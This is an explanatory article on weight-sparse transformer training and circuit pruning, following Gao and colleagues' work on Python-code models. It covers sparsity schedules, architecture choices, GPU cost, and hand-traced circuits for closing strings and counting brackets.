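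The gradual reduction might not need to take so long. The researchers found that it helped substantially, but schedules that removed most weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. A bug in their code also made the embedding, unembedding and biases go from dense to sparse in a few steps midway through training. Fixing the bug seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so they left it in.

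*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication on simple English stories, used an exponential schedule, which lowered the loss slightly. With a target of 1 nonzero weight in 500, an exponential schedule leaves about 4.5% of the weights nonzero halfway through the reduction, while a linear one leaves about 50%.

Gao and colleagues use two standard precautions to keep training stable. They clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared entry) is above 1, and they found this essential. They also raise the learning rate from zero over the first 1% of training, which let them use higher rates and reach a much lower loss.

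Training can also produce dead neurons. In the invented matrix, a limit of three weights would leave neuron C with no inputs. If a neuron also loses its outgoing weights, it no longer affects the prediction, so it gets little or no gradient and may never recover. To make this less likely, the algorithm does not zero a weight if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights. Many neurons still died, and the researchers have doubts about the rule because it raised the loss, had an unclear effect on interpretability, and may preserve irrelevant neurons that make a random sample look less monosemantic.

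Training on more tokens lowered the loss on the training distribution but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by circuit size, so by their measure longer training did not make the models easier to interpret.

### Changes to the architecture

Several changes to the GPT-2 design give zero a clear meaning or keep simple information out of the sparse weights.

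GPT-2 normalises the residual vector before each layer with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the channels and then rescales them. If the vector is (3, 0, 0), the average is 1, and subtracting it gives (2, −1, −1), so the two zero channels become nonzero. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which divides by the root-mean-square without subtracting the average, so the same vector becomes (1.73, 0, 0). RMSNorm also multiplies each channel by a learned number, which can be merged into the next weight matrix without making any zero weight nonzero.

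The researchers also limit how many activations are nonzero. At each node position, a function called AbsTopK keeps the values largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. It usually keeps one in four, so (0.2, −1.5, 0.1, 0.7) becomes (0, −1.5, 0, 0), and 512 of 2,048 residual channels stay nonzero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Weight sparsity also seems to produce some activation sparsity on its own. As the researchers removed more weights, the kurtosis of the activations rose, which means that more of their variation came from a few extreme values.

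Attention heads are 16 channels wide, compared with 64 in GPT-2, so a model of width 2,048 has 128 heads per layer. Small heads seemed more monosemantic to the researchers, though they run less efficiently on a GPU.

Some models also have attention sinks. A head's attention shares normally add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. A sink is a learned extra term in the softmax that takes up some of the attention without contributing a value. The quote-matching head from the earlier example gives an opening quote a score of 4 and other tokens 0. On three tokens with no quote, each token gets a share of 0.33 without a sink and 0.10 with a sink score of 2. If one of the three tokens is an opening quote, the sink lowers its share only from 0.96 to 0.85. In the code models, sinks made attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss.

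The model has one deliberately dense part, a bigram table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The model adds the current token's row to the final logits, so the table can store which tokens tend to follow which, as the direct path does in the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues. This lowers the loss and leaves the sparse weights free to store other information. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, which is large compared with the number of nonzero sparse weights. Each entry is easy to interpret, though, because it links one token to one possible next token.

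Most of the models have no positional embeddings, which normally encode each token's position. Leaving them out made little difference to the loss. The models can still get some positional information because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which lets a head favour recent tokens. In earlier experiments, the researchers stored positions in separate channels that the model could read but not change. They found that this improved interpretability and made activation patterns within the heads sparser.

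The evidence for these choices is uneven. The researchers tested most of them by changing one setting at a time and comparing the loss, but a lower loss does not show that a model is easier to interpret. They also ran many of the experiments at different times with slightly different settings, so the results are hard to compare across experiments.

### Model sizes and training data

A typical model in the study has 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and a context of 256 tokens. The researchers studied bracket counting and variable types in a model that OpenAI released as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. It has about 0.4 billion parameters, including the zeros. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, which would leave roughly 400,000 nonzero weights in a model of this size.

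Sparser models of a given size have smaller circuits but predict code less well. Increasing the total number of parameters improves this trade-off. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Other researchers have trained models with different levels of sparsity. The replication on English stories used two-layer models with widths of 1,024 to 4,096, in which between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used an 8-layer model of width 2,048 with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict proof steps in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It compared a dense version with versions in which 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the weights were zero, training each three times from different random starts. Even the sparsest version has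 about 42 million nonzero weights, around 100 times as many as it would have if only 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code that they generated with two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion tokens are especially simple and repetitive code, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python. The simple part follows the example of TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by a language model so that very small networks could learn to produce coherent text. The researchers hoped that simple code would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but they did not test whether it did. Some of their smaller experiments used only the simple code.

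They also trained their own tokenizer on this data, using byte-pair encoding with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, which is how `("` became a single token.

### Why the training is so expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Some of the extra compute is due to the training method, which leaves many neurons dead and may not explore the possible sets of connections efficiently. Much of it is due to ordinary GPU code, which does not skip zeros, so a model with 0.4 billion parameters takes about as much computation per token as a dense model of the same size, even if 99.9% of the multiplications are by zero.

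Skipping the zeros is difficult because of how GPUs multiply matrices. A GPU copies a block of numbers from its main memory into a small, fast memory, and units called Tensor Cores then multiply the whole block at once. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights has about 33 nonzero entries out of 32,768. The GPU can either move and multiply the whole block to use those 33 numbers, or look up each one separately and multiply them on its general-purpose units, called CUDA cores. On an Nvidia H100, the Tensor Cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the CUDA cores about 60 trillion.

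The CUDA cores are therefore about 16 times slower. If looking up scattered numbers took no extra time, they would be faster whenever fewer than 1 weight in 16 was nonzero. In practice, the researchers found that the CUDA cores were faster only when fewer than about 1 in 100 was nonzero.

A chip designed for sparse models would help, but it would need extra wiring to send any weight to any arithmetic unit, leaving less space for the units themselves. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered zeros can never run as efficiently as dense ones, and that training a frontier model this way is infeasible.

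### Possible ways to reduce the cost

Nvidia's Sparse Tensor Cores can skip some zeros if at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the chip uses the stored positions of the remaining weights to select the matching inputs, so it does half the multiplications on the same hardware. This can at most double the speed. Gao and colleagues measured a smaller gain, mainly when 1% to 50% of the weights were nonzero.

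The 2:4 pattern also causes trouble in training, because backpropagation multiplies by the transposed matrix, which may not fit the pattern. For example, if four rows of four weights all have their nonzero weights in the first two columns, each row has two zeros and fits the pattern. But the first row of the transposed matrix then has four nonzero weights, so it doesn't fit.

Selecting the largest entries also takes significant time. PyTorch, the library the researchers used, does it by sorting. A faster way is to guess a cutoff and count the entries above it. In the invented matrix, a cutoff of 0.5 keeps two weights, which is too few, and a cutoff of 0.2 keeps the required four. Approximate selection would be faster still, and it does not seem to harm the models as long as the last few steps are exact. However, one approximate method made training worse because it divided the entries into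 groups that lined up with the rows of the matrix.

The weight gradients are harder to speed up. For each weight matrix, a training step involves three multiplications that take about equal compute: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the gradient back to the layer's input, and one to compute the gradient of the weights. The first two use the sparse weights, but the third multiplies activations by gradients, both of which are mostly or entirely nonzero. Even if the first two took no time, the three together would be at most three times faster.

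The algorithm needs gradients only for the weights it will keep, but it can select those weights only after computing the updates. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating the selection or spreading the work over many steps. Storing fewer optimizer moments would save memory but noticeably harmed training in their early experiments. They also mention simpler optimizers and better ways to restart dead neurons. Most of these changes would have required rebuilding their code, which they chose to keep easy to experiment with.

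OpenAI describes two ways forward: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, and finding cheaper ways to train interpretable ones.

### Later work on cheaper sparse models

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, reports that weight-sparse training still takes substantially more compute than ordinary training. It also lists interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an open problem.

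Some of the engineering has improved. The code for the replication on English stories trains about three times faster than the original in its developer's tests, which partly offsets the extra compute without changing the method. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a storage format that lets sparse Tensor Cores work with scattered zeros, but it is for running moderately sparse models, not training them. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) also covers training, combining new GPU code with a mild penalty that produces more than 99% sparsity in the feed-forward (MLP) layers with negligible loss of performance. But the sparse code models also have scattered zeros in their attention layers and embeddings.

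Restarting dead neurons has worked in a related kind of model, though not at every size. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on TinyStories. The models had dense weights but only a few active neurons per MLP layer. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to any neuron that was active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. In their main model, which has 8,192 neurons per layer and allows 8 to be active at a time, 3.5% of neurons were dead at the end. In a model twice as wide with the same 8 active neurons, 22.9% were dead.

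Activation sparsity also requires a much smaller increase in model size than weight sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues estimated from 35 models that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) applies activation sparsity to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before each MLP layer, its ParityTransformer replaces the residual vector with a combination of a few features from a very large fixed set. Storing a direction for every feature would take too much memory, so the GPU calculates each direction from the feature's index as needed. The calculation makes any two directions nearly perpendicular.

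Mack and colleagues report that their models took about 8 to 14 times as long to train as dense models with similar capability. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 6.7 times as many tokens as its dense counterpart and took 1.22 times as long per token, or about 8 times as long overall. For a 205-million-parameter model, the figures were 9.4 and 1.47, or about 14 times as long overall. The MLP layers that read the features still have dense weights, so interference would still be a problem for anyone tracing connections between features.

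In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used a fixed sparsity pattern for some of the weights. Each MLP layer has 768 small networks, called experts, and a router selects 38 of them for each token. An expert reads all 768 residual channels, passes them through eight hidden neurons, and writes to one channel that it shares with no other expert in the layer. Each neuron therefore has only one outgoing connection. Because the designers choose these connections before training, the GPU does not have to search for them among scattered zeros.

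With almost the same computation per token as a dense model, this design reached a slightly lower loss (2.417, compared with 2.452), and its output channels were easier for a language model to describe. However, it has to store 274 million parameters instead of 104 million. Restricting which channels each expert can write to also raises the loss, since a standard mixture-of-experts model, in which every expert can write to every channel, reached 2.22 with about 3% more computation. The restriction applies only to what the MLP neurons write. Each neuron still reads all 768 channels, whereas in the sparse code models both the incoming and the outgoing weights are mostly zero.

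## Isolating the circuit for a Python task

Most of the weight-sparse models have a million or more nonzero weights, too many for a person to read one by one. Gao and colleagues therefore chose 20 narrow behaviours and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could while preserving the behaviour. The size of the remaining circuit is their main measure of how interpretable a model is.

### Twenty choices between two completions

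Each task consists of pairs of prompts that need different next tokens. The table shows five of the tasks, using short prompts written to match the researchers' descriptions. The original prompts can be up to 256 tokens long.

| Task | One prompt | Correct next token | Other prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote type | `print("hello` | `")` | `print('hello` | `')` |
| Bracket depth | `values = [5, 3` | `]` | `values = [[5, 3` | `]]` |
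| Set or string | `current = set()`, more code, then `current` | `.add` | `current = ""`, the same code, then `current` | `+=` |
| For or while | `for item` | `in` | `while item` | `:` |
| With-as | `with open("data.txt")` | `as` | `f = open("data.txt")` | new line |

The two prompts in each pair end in the same token, so the model's bigram table, which depends only on the current token, makes the same prediction for both. To distinguish them, the model has to use earlier tokens. In the for-or-while task, the relevant word comes just before the last token, but in the set-or-string task, the model has to connect a variable to the value assigned to it several lines earlier.

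The other tasks include copying a variable name in a class definition, choosing between a colon and a comma depending on whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list, and choosing between `enumerate` and `range` depending on how many variables a loop has. In another task, Python's syntax does not determine the answer, and the model predicts from the file's name alone whether a program will open the file for reading or writing.

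The tokenizer also influenced the task design. The quote task uses `("` and `('` because each always forms its own token, whereas the tokenizer may handle a lone quotation mark in various ways. In the bracket task, a row in the middle of a nested list would normally end in `],`, which is a single token, so a prediction of `]` is unlikely to mean that another row follows.

The researchers measure performance by the cross-entropy loss on the correct token. Unless they specify otherwise, a circuit must reach an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the correct token a probability of 0.86.

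### Learning which nodes to keep

Each node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read or write of a residual channel, and can be either included in the circuit or left out. An 8-layer model with 2,048 residual channels and four times as many neurons per MLP layer has about 180,000 nodes. That allows too many combinations to test them all, so Gao and colleagues use gradient descent to search for a good one.

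They give each node a learnable number τ between −1 and 1. If τ is above zero, the node stays in the circuit and its mask m is 1. Otherwise m is 0, and the node's average activation replaces its actual one:

activation used = m × (actual activation) + (1 − m) × (average activation)

The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position, so a circuit cannot include a neuron at the opening quote and leave it out elsewhere. The model's weights do not change during pruning.

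The averages come from the model's whole pretraining data, not from the task's prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 inside strings and 0 elsewhere, and a tenth of all tokens are inside strings, so its average is 0.4. On the quote task, the model always makes its prediction inside a string, so ablating the neuron changes its activation there from 4 to 0.4. If the prediction depends on detecting that the position is inside a string, this neuron has to be in the circuit, even though its activation is the same on both prompts of a pair.

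The masks are trained to minimise

loss = task loss + c × k

where k is the number of nodes in the circuit and c is the price of keeping one node. The search for good settings starts with c at 0.0001, so 1,000 extra nodes are worth keeping only if they lower the task loss by more than 0.1.

Gradient descent cannot train τ directly, because m jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is flat everywhere else. A small change in τ usually leaves the circuit exactly as it was, so the gradient is zero. Gao and colleagues keep the jump when they run the model but, when they compute gradients, replace its slope with that of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. This is called a surrogate gradient. With the sigmoid s and a temperature T, the slope is

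s(τ/T) × (1 − s(τ/T)) / T

At the starting temperature of 1, the slope is 0.25 when τ is 0 and about 0.20 when τ is 1 or −1, so every node's τ can still change. At a temperature of 0.1, the slope would be 2.5 when τ is 0 and nearly zero when τ is 1 or −1.

*Adding New Tasks to a Single Network with Weight Transformations using Binary Masks* (2018) explains why this works for masks of the same kind. As long as the replacement curve always rises, each number moves in the direction indicated by the gradient for its mask. That gradient is only an estimate, because it describes a very small change in m, but m can only switch between 0 and 1, and a full switch may have a different effect.

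### One update on three nodes

Suppose three nodes are candidates for the quote task's circuit: an attention value channel that carries the quote type, a neuron that is active in comments, and a neuron that strengthens the quote signal. The first two are currently in the circuit and the third is not. This example uses a penalty of 0.05 per node and ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4, whereas Gao and colleagues use much smaller penalties and the AdamW optimizer.

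For each node, backpropagation gives the gradient of the task loss with respect to m. This gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation used, multiplied by the difference between the actual and average activations. If it is negative, keeping the node should lower the task loss. Adding the penalty for keeping the node gives the total gradient for m. The change in τ is −0.4 × 0.25 × the total gradient, since the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25 for all three nodes.

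| Node | τ before | Task gradient | Total with price | τ after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote-type channel | 0.100 | −0.50 | −0.45 | 0.145 | Stays in |
| Comment neuron | 0.003 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.001 | Drops out |
| Quote-strengthening neuron | −0.010 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.010 | Comes back |

The comment neuron seems to help very slightly on this batch, but by less than the penalty for keeping it. The third neuron can return to the circuit because the model still computes its actual activation before replacing it, so backpropagation can estimate the effect of restoring it.

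The search starts with τ at about 0.1 for every node, plus a little random noise, so pruning begins with nearly the whole model and removes nodes from it. Each batch contains 64 pairs of prompts.

### From masks to a finished circuit

The circuit rarely has exactly the target loss of 0.15 at the end of training, so Gao and colleagues use binary search to find the number of nodes that meets the target. If the 400 highest-ranked nodes give a loss of 0.10 and the top 200 give 0.30, they try 300 next. The final size sometimes differs substantially from the size after training.

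Pruned models also tend to be badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities are too high or too low for how often they are right. To correct this, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, though they are unsure whether this correction is justified in general. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and a circuit always gives the correct one a logit 1 higher than the other. The correct token then has a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the same circuit now meets the target.

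The results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, the penalty per node and the temperature. The researchers use an automatic tuning program, CARBS, to choose eight of these settings separately for each combination of model and task. Each combination takes 256 pruning runs, so the 20 tasks take 5,120 runs per model. The first runs generally give poor circuits, and later runs give much better ones.

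Even after tuning, the algorithm often leaves in nodes that have almost no effect. The researchers removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely. They also tried pruning with a smooth approximation of the number of nodes, similar to the penalty they had tested for training sparse weights, but this did not beat the method with the step function.

### Why the masks apply to nodes

Gao and colleagues would ideally remove individual edges, but they chose nodes because the computation is simpler. Masking edges requires one number per weight rather than one per activation, and a dense model with 180,000 nodes of this kind has about 400 million weights. Edge masks are possible with a coarser or more elaborate setup. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient-based optimisation to prune edges.

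Once the nodes are fixed, every nonzero weight between two of them counts as an edge, so one neuron with one read and one write has 3 nodes and 2 edges. The link between a write to a channel and a later read of the same channel is not an edge, because it has no weight. Queries and keys usually work in pairs but have separate masks, so a matching pair generally counts as two nodes. The researchers say in hindsight that each pair should have shared a mask.

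The number of edges depends on how densely the nodes connect. Suppose a circuit has three neurons that read from four channels and write to two. In a dense model, the neurons have 12 incoming and 6 outgoing weights, for a total of 18 edges. In a sparse model where each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight within the circuit, the same nine nodes have 6 edges.

Gao and colleagues summarise a model by taking the geometric mean of the number of edges in its circuits across the tasks. For circuits of 10, 100 and 10,000 edges, the geometric mean is 215, whereas the ordinary average is 3,370. One very large circuit therefore affects the geometric mean less, but a model can have a low geometric mean even when its circuit for one task is far too large to read.

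### Smaller circuits than in dense models

Gao and colleagues mainly compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss. If the losses differed, the sparse model might have small circuits simply because it had learned less. They pruned both models to a range of target losses and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss. They could make the circuits as accurate as they wanted by allowing more edges.

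The two kinds of model also seem to predict the same tokens poorly. The per-token losses of a sparse and a dense model had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starts. This makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show that the models reach their predictions in the same way.

Some of the 16-fold difference could come from measuring circuit size in edges, since a sparse model has fewer weights between any given set of nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found a case where this explained the whole difference. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained image classifier, retrained it, and used a similar method to find the circuit for each of 100 image classes. The circuits in the pruned models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those in the dense model, but no fewer nodes. The dense circuits contained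 15.0% of all nodes on average, and the circuits in the four main pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

Zhang started from a dense model and kept at least a tenth of its weights, while Gao and colleagues enforced sparsity for most of training and kept as few as 1 weight in 1,000. Training this way may also reduce the number of nodes. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* measured circuit size in nodes and mostly reproduced the original result on English text. On two of its three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. Fewer nodes were therefore part of the benefit in those models, but the replication does not show how much of the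 16-fold reduction in the Python models would remain if circuit size were measured in nodes.

### Learned masks and attribution scores

A pruning method that takes less compute gives each node an attribution score, which uses the gradient to estimate how much the node affects the task loss, and keeps the nodes with the highest scores. Gao and colleagues found that their learned masks gave much smaller circuits than this method at every target loss.

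One likely reason is that attribution scores each node separately while the rest of the model is intact. If two neurons carry the same signal and either would be enough, both can get equally high scores and end up in the circuit. With learned masks, once the first neuron is in the circuit, adding the second may not improve performance enough to justify a larger circuit. Mask learning can also account for how nodes affect each other once most of the model has been removed.

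This flexibility means the optimisation can arrive at a combination of ablations that happens to give the right answer, even if the resulting circuit works differently from the full model. This occurred with some pruned circuits in the replication on English text.

### Removing the circuit from the model

Reaching the target loss shows that a circuit is sufficient for the task, but the model might have another way to do it. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the opposite test, which they call inverse pruning. They mean-ablated the nodes in the circuit, left the rest intact, and measured the task loss. The loss became much worse, although the circuit was only a tiny fraction of the model. Removing larger, more accurate circuits made the loss slightly worse still.

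The test is good evidence that the rest of the model cannot fully replace these nodes. But as with the circuits that Li and Subramani tested, it does not show that the nodes are specific to the task.

### The trade-off between capability and circuit size

Gao and colleagues also compared sparse models with different numbers of total and nonzero weights, plotting pretraining loss, their measure of capability, against average circuit size. The best models form a frontier along which lower loss comes with larger circuits. They tested models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights (L0), and the average circuits ranged from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges.

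The two kinds of size have different effects:

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Higher | Smaller |
| More total weights, same number nonzero | Lower | Smaller |

Changing L0 alone therefore moves a model along the frontier, while increasing the total size shifts the frontier. The researchers made the models larger by widening the layers without adding more.

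A wider model with the same L0 can do everything the narrower one can, because it can leave the extra neurons and channels unused. It also has more places to put each nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying which weights are nonzero takes about L0 × log N bits, where N is the total number of weights. With 1 million nonzero weights, increasing N from 17 million to 1.1 billion raises this rough estimate from 24 million to 30 million bits. This added capacity grows slowly with N, but the number of connections a person has to read stays the same. Those connections are spread over more neurons and channels, so each has fewer.

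The frontier covers only small models. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Gao and colleagues still list the difficulty of going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a limitation.

Even on optimistic assumptions, the researchers expect their method to give extremely large circuits for the more complex behaviour of more capable models, and people might need automated tools to understand them. They also think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. OpenAI calls the early results promising but says they don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

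### What circuit size leaves out

A circuit with few edges can still be hard to understand. A neuron with two inputs might respond to an odd mixture of concepts, or its exact activation might matter in a way that no short description captures. Gao and colleagues therefore treat circuit size as a proxy for how easy a circuit is to understand. They checked this proxy by interpreting three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, but they had chosen circuits that looked simple. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

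A node is easier to explain if it is either on or off, so in one experiment the researchers replaced each activation in a circuit with one of two fixed values and measured the task loss again. The loss rose from 0.15 to an average of roughly 0.25 to 0.5, depending on the model. The results were noisy, but at a given total size, models with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse. By this measure, making a model sparser made it less interpretable, even though its circuits became smaller.

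Some nodes that fail this test are still easy to understand. In the bracket-depth task, one node has three levels, for code outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Forcing it to take only two values loses information.

The task loss also rewards a circuit for giving the correct answer, even if the full model does not. Suppose the full model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct token on some prompt. A circuit that assigns it 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, while one that reproduces the model's 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds a term to the loss that penalises any difference between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. Zhang instead trains each circuit to reproduce the model's decisions and compares circuits that do so equally well.

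Circuit size depends on the search and the ablation method as well as the model. Pruning finds a circuit that is sufficient for the task, but a better search might find a smaller one. Tuning the pruning settings for each model and task helps find small circuits in every model, but if pruning still works less well on dense models, the 16-fold figure overstates the real difference. In the replication on English text, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation in the same models.

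## Closing a string and counting brackets, edge by edge

Two of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand are simple enough to redraw from a description. One closes a string with the matching quotation mark, and the other closes a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The researchers tested their description of each node with activation patching. They are confident that the string circuit works as described on the task's prompts, and "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit.

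The two circuits come from different models. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the documentation for the released code, the string circuit is from an older model with 118 million parameters, including those that are zero. OpenAI trained it with a somewhat different method that used several levels of sparsity at once. The bracket circuit is from a model with 475 million parameters, and only this larger model has attention sinks.

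### The string-closing circuit

The circuit begins at the token that opens the string. The token `("` has a signal on residual channel 207, and `('` has one on channel 205. In the first MLP layer (layer 0), neuron 863 reads channel 207 and responds to double quotes, while neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and responds to single quotes.

Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 is positive on either kind of opening quote, so it marks where a string begins. Channel 460 is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so its sign indicates the type of quote. Gao and colleagues describe 985 and 460 as neurons in one passage, but their diagram shows them as residual channels.

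The circuit's next step is in layer 10, where attention head 82 uses channel 985 for its key and channel 460 for its value. At the last token of the string, the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to channel 83. A positive value there favours `")`, and a negative value favours `')`.

The circuit has nine edges:

| Layer | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 0, MLP | Channel 207 | Neuron 863 |
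| 0, MLP | Channel 205 | Neuron 2790 |
| 0, MLP | Neuron 863 | Channel 985 |
| 0, MLP | Neuron 863 | Channel 460 |
| 0, MLP | Neuron 2790 | Channel 985 |
| 0, MLP | Neuron 2790 | Channel 460 |
| 10, attention | Channel 985 | Key channel 1 of head 82 |
| 10, attention | Channel 460 | Value channel 0 of head 82 |
| 10, attention | Value channel 0 of head 82 | Channel 83 |

The 12 nodes are the two neurons, the head's query, key and value channels, four reads (of channels 205, 207, 460 and 985) and three writes (to channels 460, 985 and 83). Channels 460 and 985 count twice because layer 0 writes to them and layer 10 reads from them. OpenAI describes the same circuit with a shorter list of five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel.

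### Two prompts through the string circuit

The following example uses the real wiring with simplified numbers. The opening quote puts a 1 on its own channel, and each neuron's activation equals the value it reads. Neuron 863 adds its activation to channels 985 and 460. Neuron 2790 adds its activation to channel 985 and subtracts it from channel 460. Head 82 has a constant query of 4, reads its key from channel 985 and its value from channel 460, and writes to channel 83 with a weight of 2. The logit of `")` is channel 83, and the logit of `')` is minus channel 83.

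| Quantity | `print("hello` | `print('hello` |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 207 at the opening quote | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 205 at the opening quote | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 863 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2790 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 985 (any quote) | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 460 (type of quote) | 1 | −1 |
| Attention from `hello` to the opening quote | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Channel 83 at `hello` | 1.93 | −1.93 |
| Probability of the correct closing token | 0.98 | 0.98 |

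The head needs two separate signals because the key must be the same for both kinds of quote, but the value must differ between them. If the key came from channel 460, an opening single quote would have a score of −4, and the head would give it less than 1% of its attention.

The two channels also differ under patching. On the double-quoted prompt, changing channel 460 from 1 to −1 reverses the answer, and the probability of `")` falls from 0.98 to 0.02. Setting channel 985 to 0 instead makes the head attend equally to all three tokens rather than more to the opening quote. The probability of `")` then falls to 0.79, and in a longer string it would be close to 0.5.

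### Testing the constant query

Gao and colleagues treat the query channel as a constant, so it is a node with no incoming edge in the circuit. The head therefore uses the same query at every position, whatever the current token is.

To test this simplification, the researchers fixed the query at one value across the whole pretraining distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms). Zeroing the head's output raised the loss by 0.000147 nats per token, so fixing the query did about 18% as much damage. The approximation is good, but the small increase in loss suggests that the real query varies somewhat in ways the model uses on other text.

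### The bracket-counting circuit

The circuit that chooses between `]` and `]]` has three steps:

1. **Detecting brackets.** The embedding of `[` writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711. In layer 2, value channel 12 of attention head 125 adds these three signals together, which makes it active at every opening bracket.
2. **Averaging.** The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so every token in the context gets the same share of attention. The head's output is therefore the average of the bracket signal over all tokens so far. It writes this average to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the nesting depth.
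3. **Applying a threshold.** In layer 4, query channel 4 of attention head 80 reads channel 1249. The head has a strong attention sink, which takes nearly all the attention unless the query is large. On nested lists the query is large enough for the head to write a positive value to channel 1079, which favours `]]`.

The circuit ignores the embedding of the final token. The researchers' simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, which matches these steps if the three embedding channels count as one. Under that count, the edges run from the embedding to the first head's value, from that value to channel 1249, from channel 1249 to the second head's query, and from the second head's value to channel 1079.

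Suppose the bracket signal is 1 on `[` and 0 on every other token. In a context of ten tokens, a flat list has one opening bracket, for an average of 0.1, and a nested list has two, for an average of 0.2. Suppose also that head 80's query is 100 times this average, its key is 1 on every token, and its sink has a score of 17. The share of attention left for the ten real tokens is

10e^q / (10e^q + e^17)

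where q is the query. For the flat list, q is 10 and the share is 0.01. For the nested list, q is 20 and the share is 0.995. If the head's value is 1 on every token, it writes this share to channel 1079. Doubling the average thus takes the output from almost 0 to almost 1.

Without the sink, ten tokens with equal scores would each get a tenth of the attention whether the query was 10 or 20, so the head would produce the same output for both lists. Because the sink's score is fixed, the tokens' total share of the attention changes with the query.

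### Parts of the bracket circuit removed by hand

To get such a short description, the researchers had to remove two further parts of the pruned circuit and rescale the nodes that remained.

The first part was in attention layer 3, which also writes to channel 1249. One of its heads does essentially the same thing as the averaging head in layer 2, and another copies that head's result. The two layers' writes were highly correlated on the bracket task and across the pretraining data, so Gao and colleagues concluded that layer 3 amplifies layer 2's signal. They removed layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up layer 2's write.

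For example, suppose layer 2 writes 0.1 on a flat list and 0.2 on a nested list, and layer 3 adds 0.15 and 0.3. The totals are 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying layer 2's write by 2.5 gives the same totals without layer 3.

The second part was the last MLP layer, layer 7, which reads channel 1079 and helps turn it into logits. Removing this layer increases the loss, but the circuit still works without it if the write to channel 1079 is rescaled. Gao and colleagues compare this rescaling with the scale and shift that their pruning method already applies to the final logits.

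Rescaling can make a circuit look simpler than it is. If layer 3 also carried information about function calls, for instance, replacing it with a multiple of layer 2's write would hide that second role. The researchers checked for this by replacing each part with a linear function and measuring the loss on pretraining data:

| Part | Loss increase with a linear replacement (nats per token) | Loss increase with zero ablation (nats per token) |
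|---|---|---|
| Layer 3's write to channel 1249 | 0.0007 | 0.004 |
| The last MLP layer's output | 0.000058 | 0.000269 |

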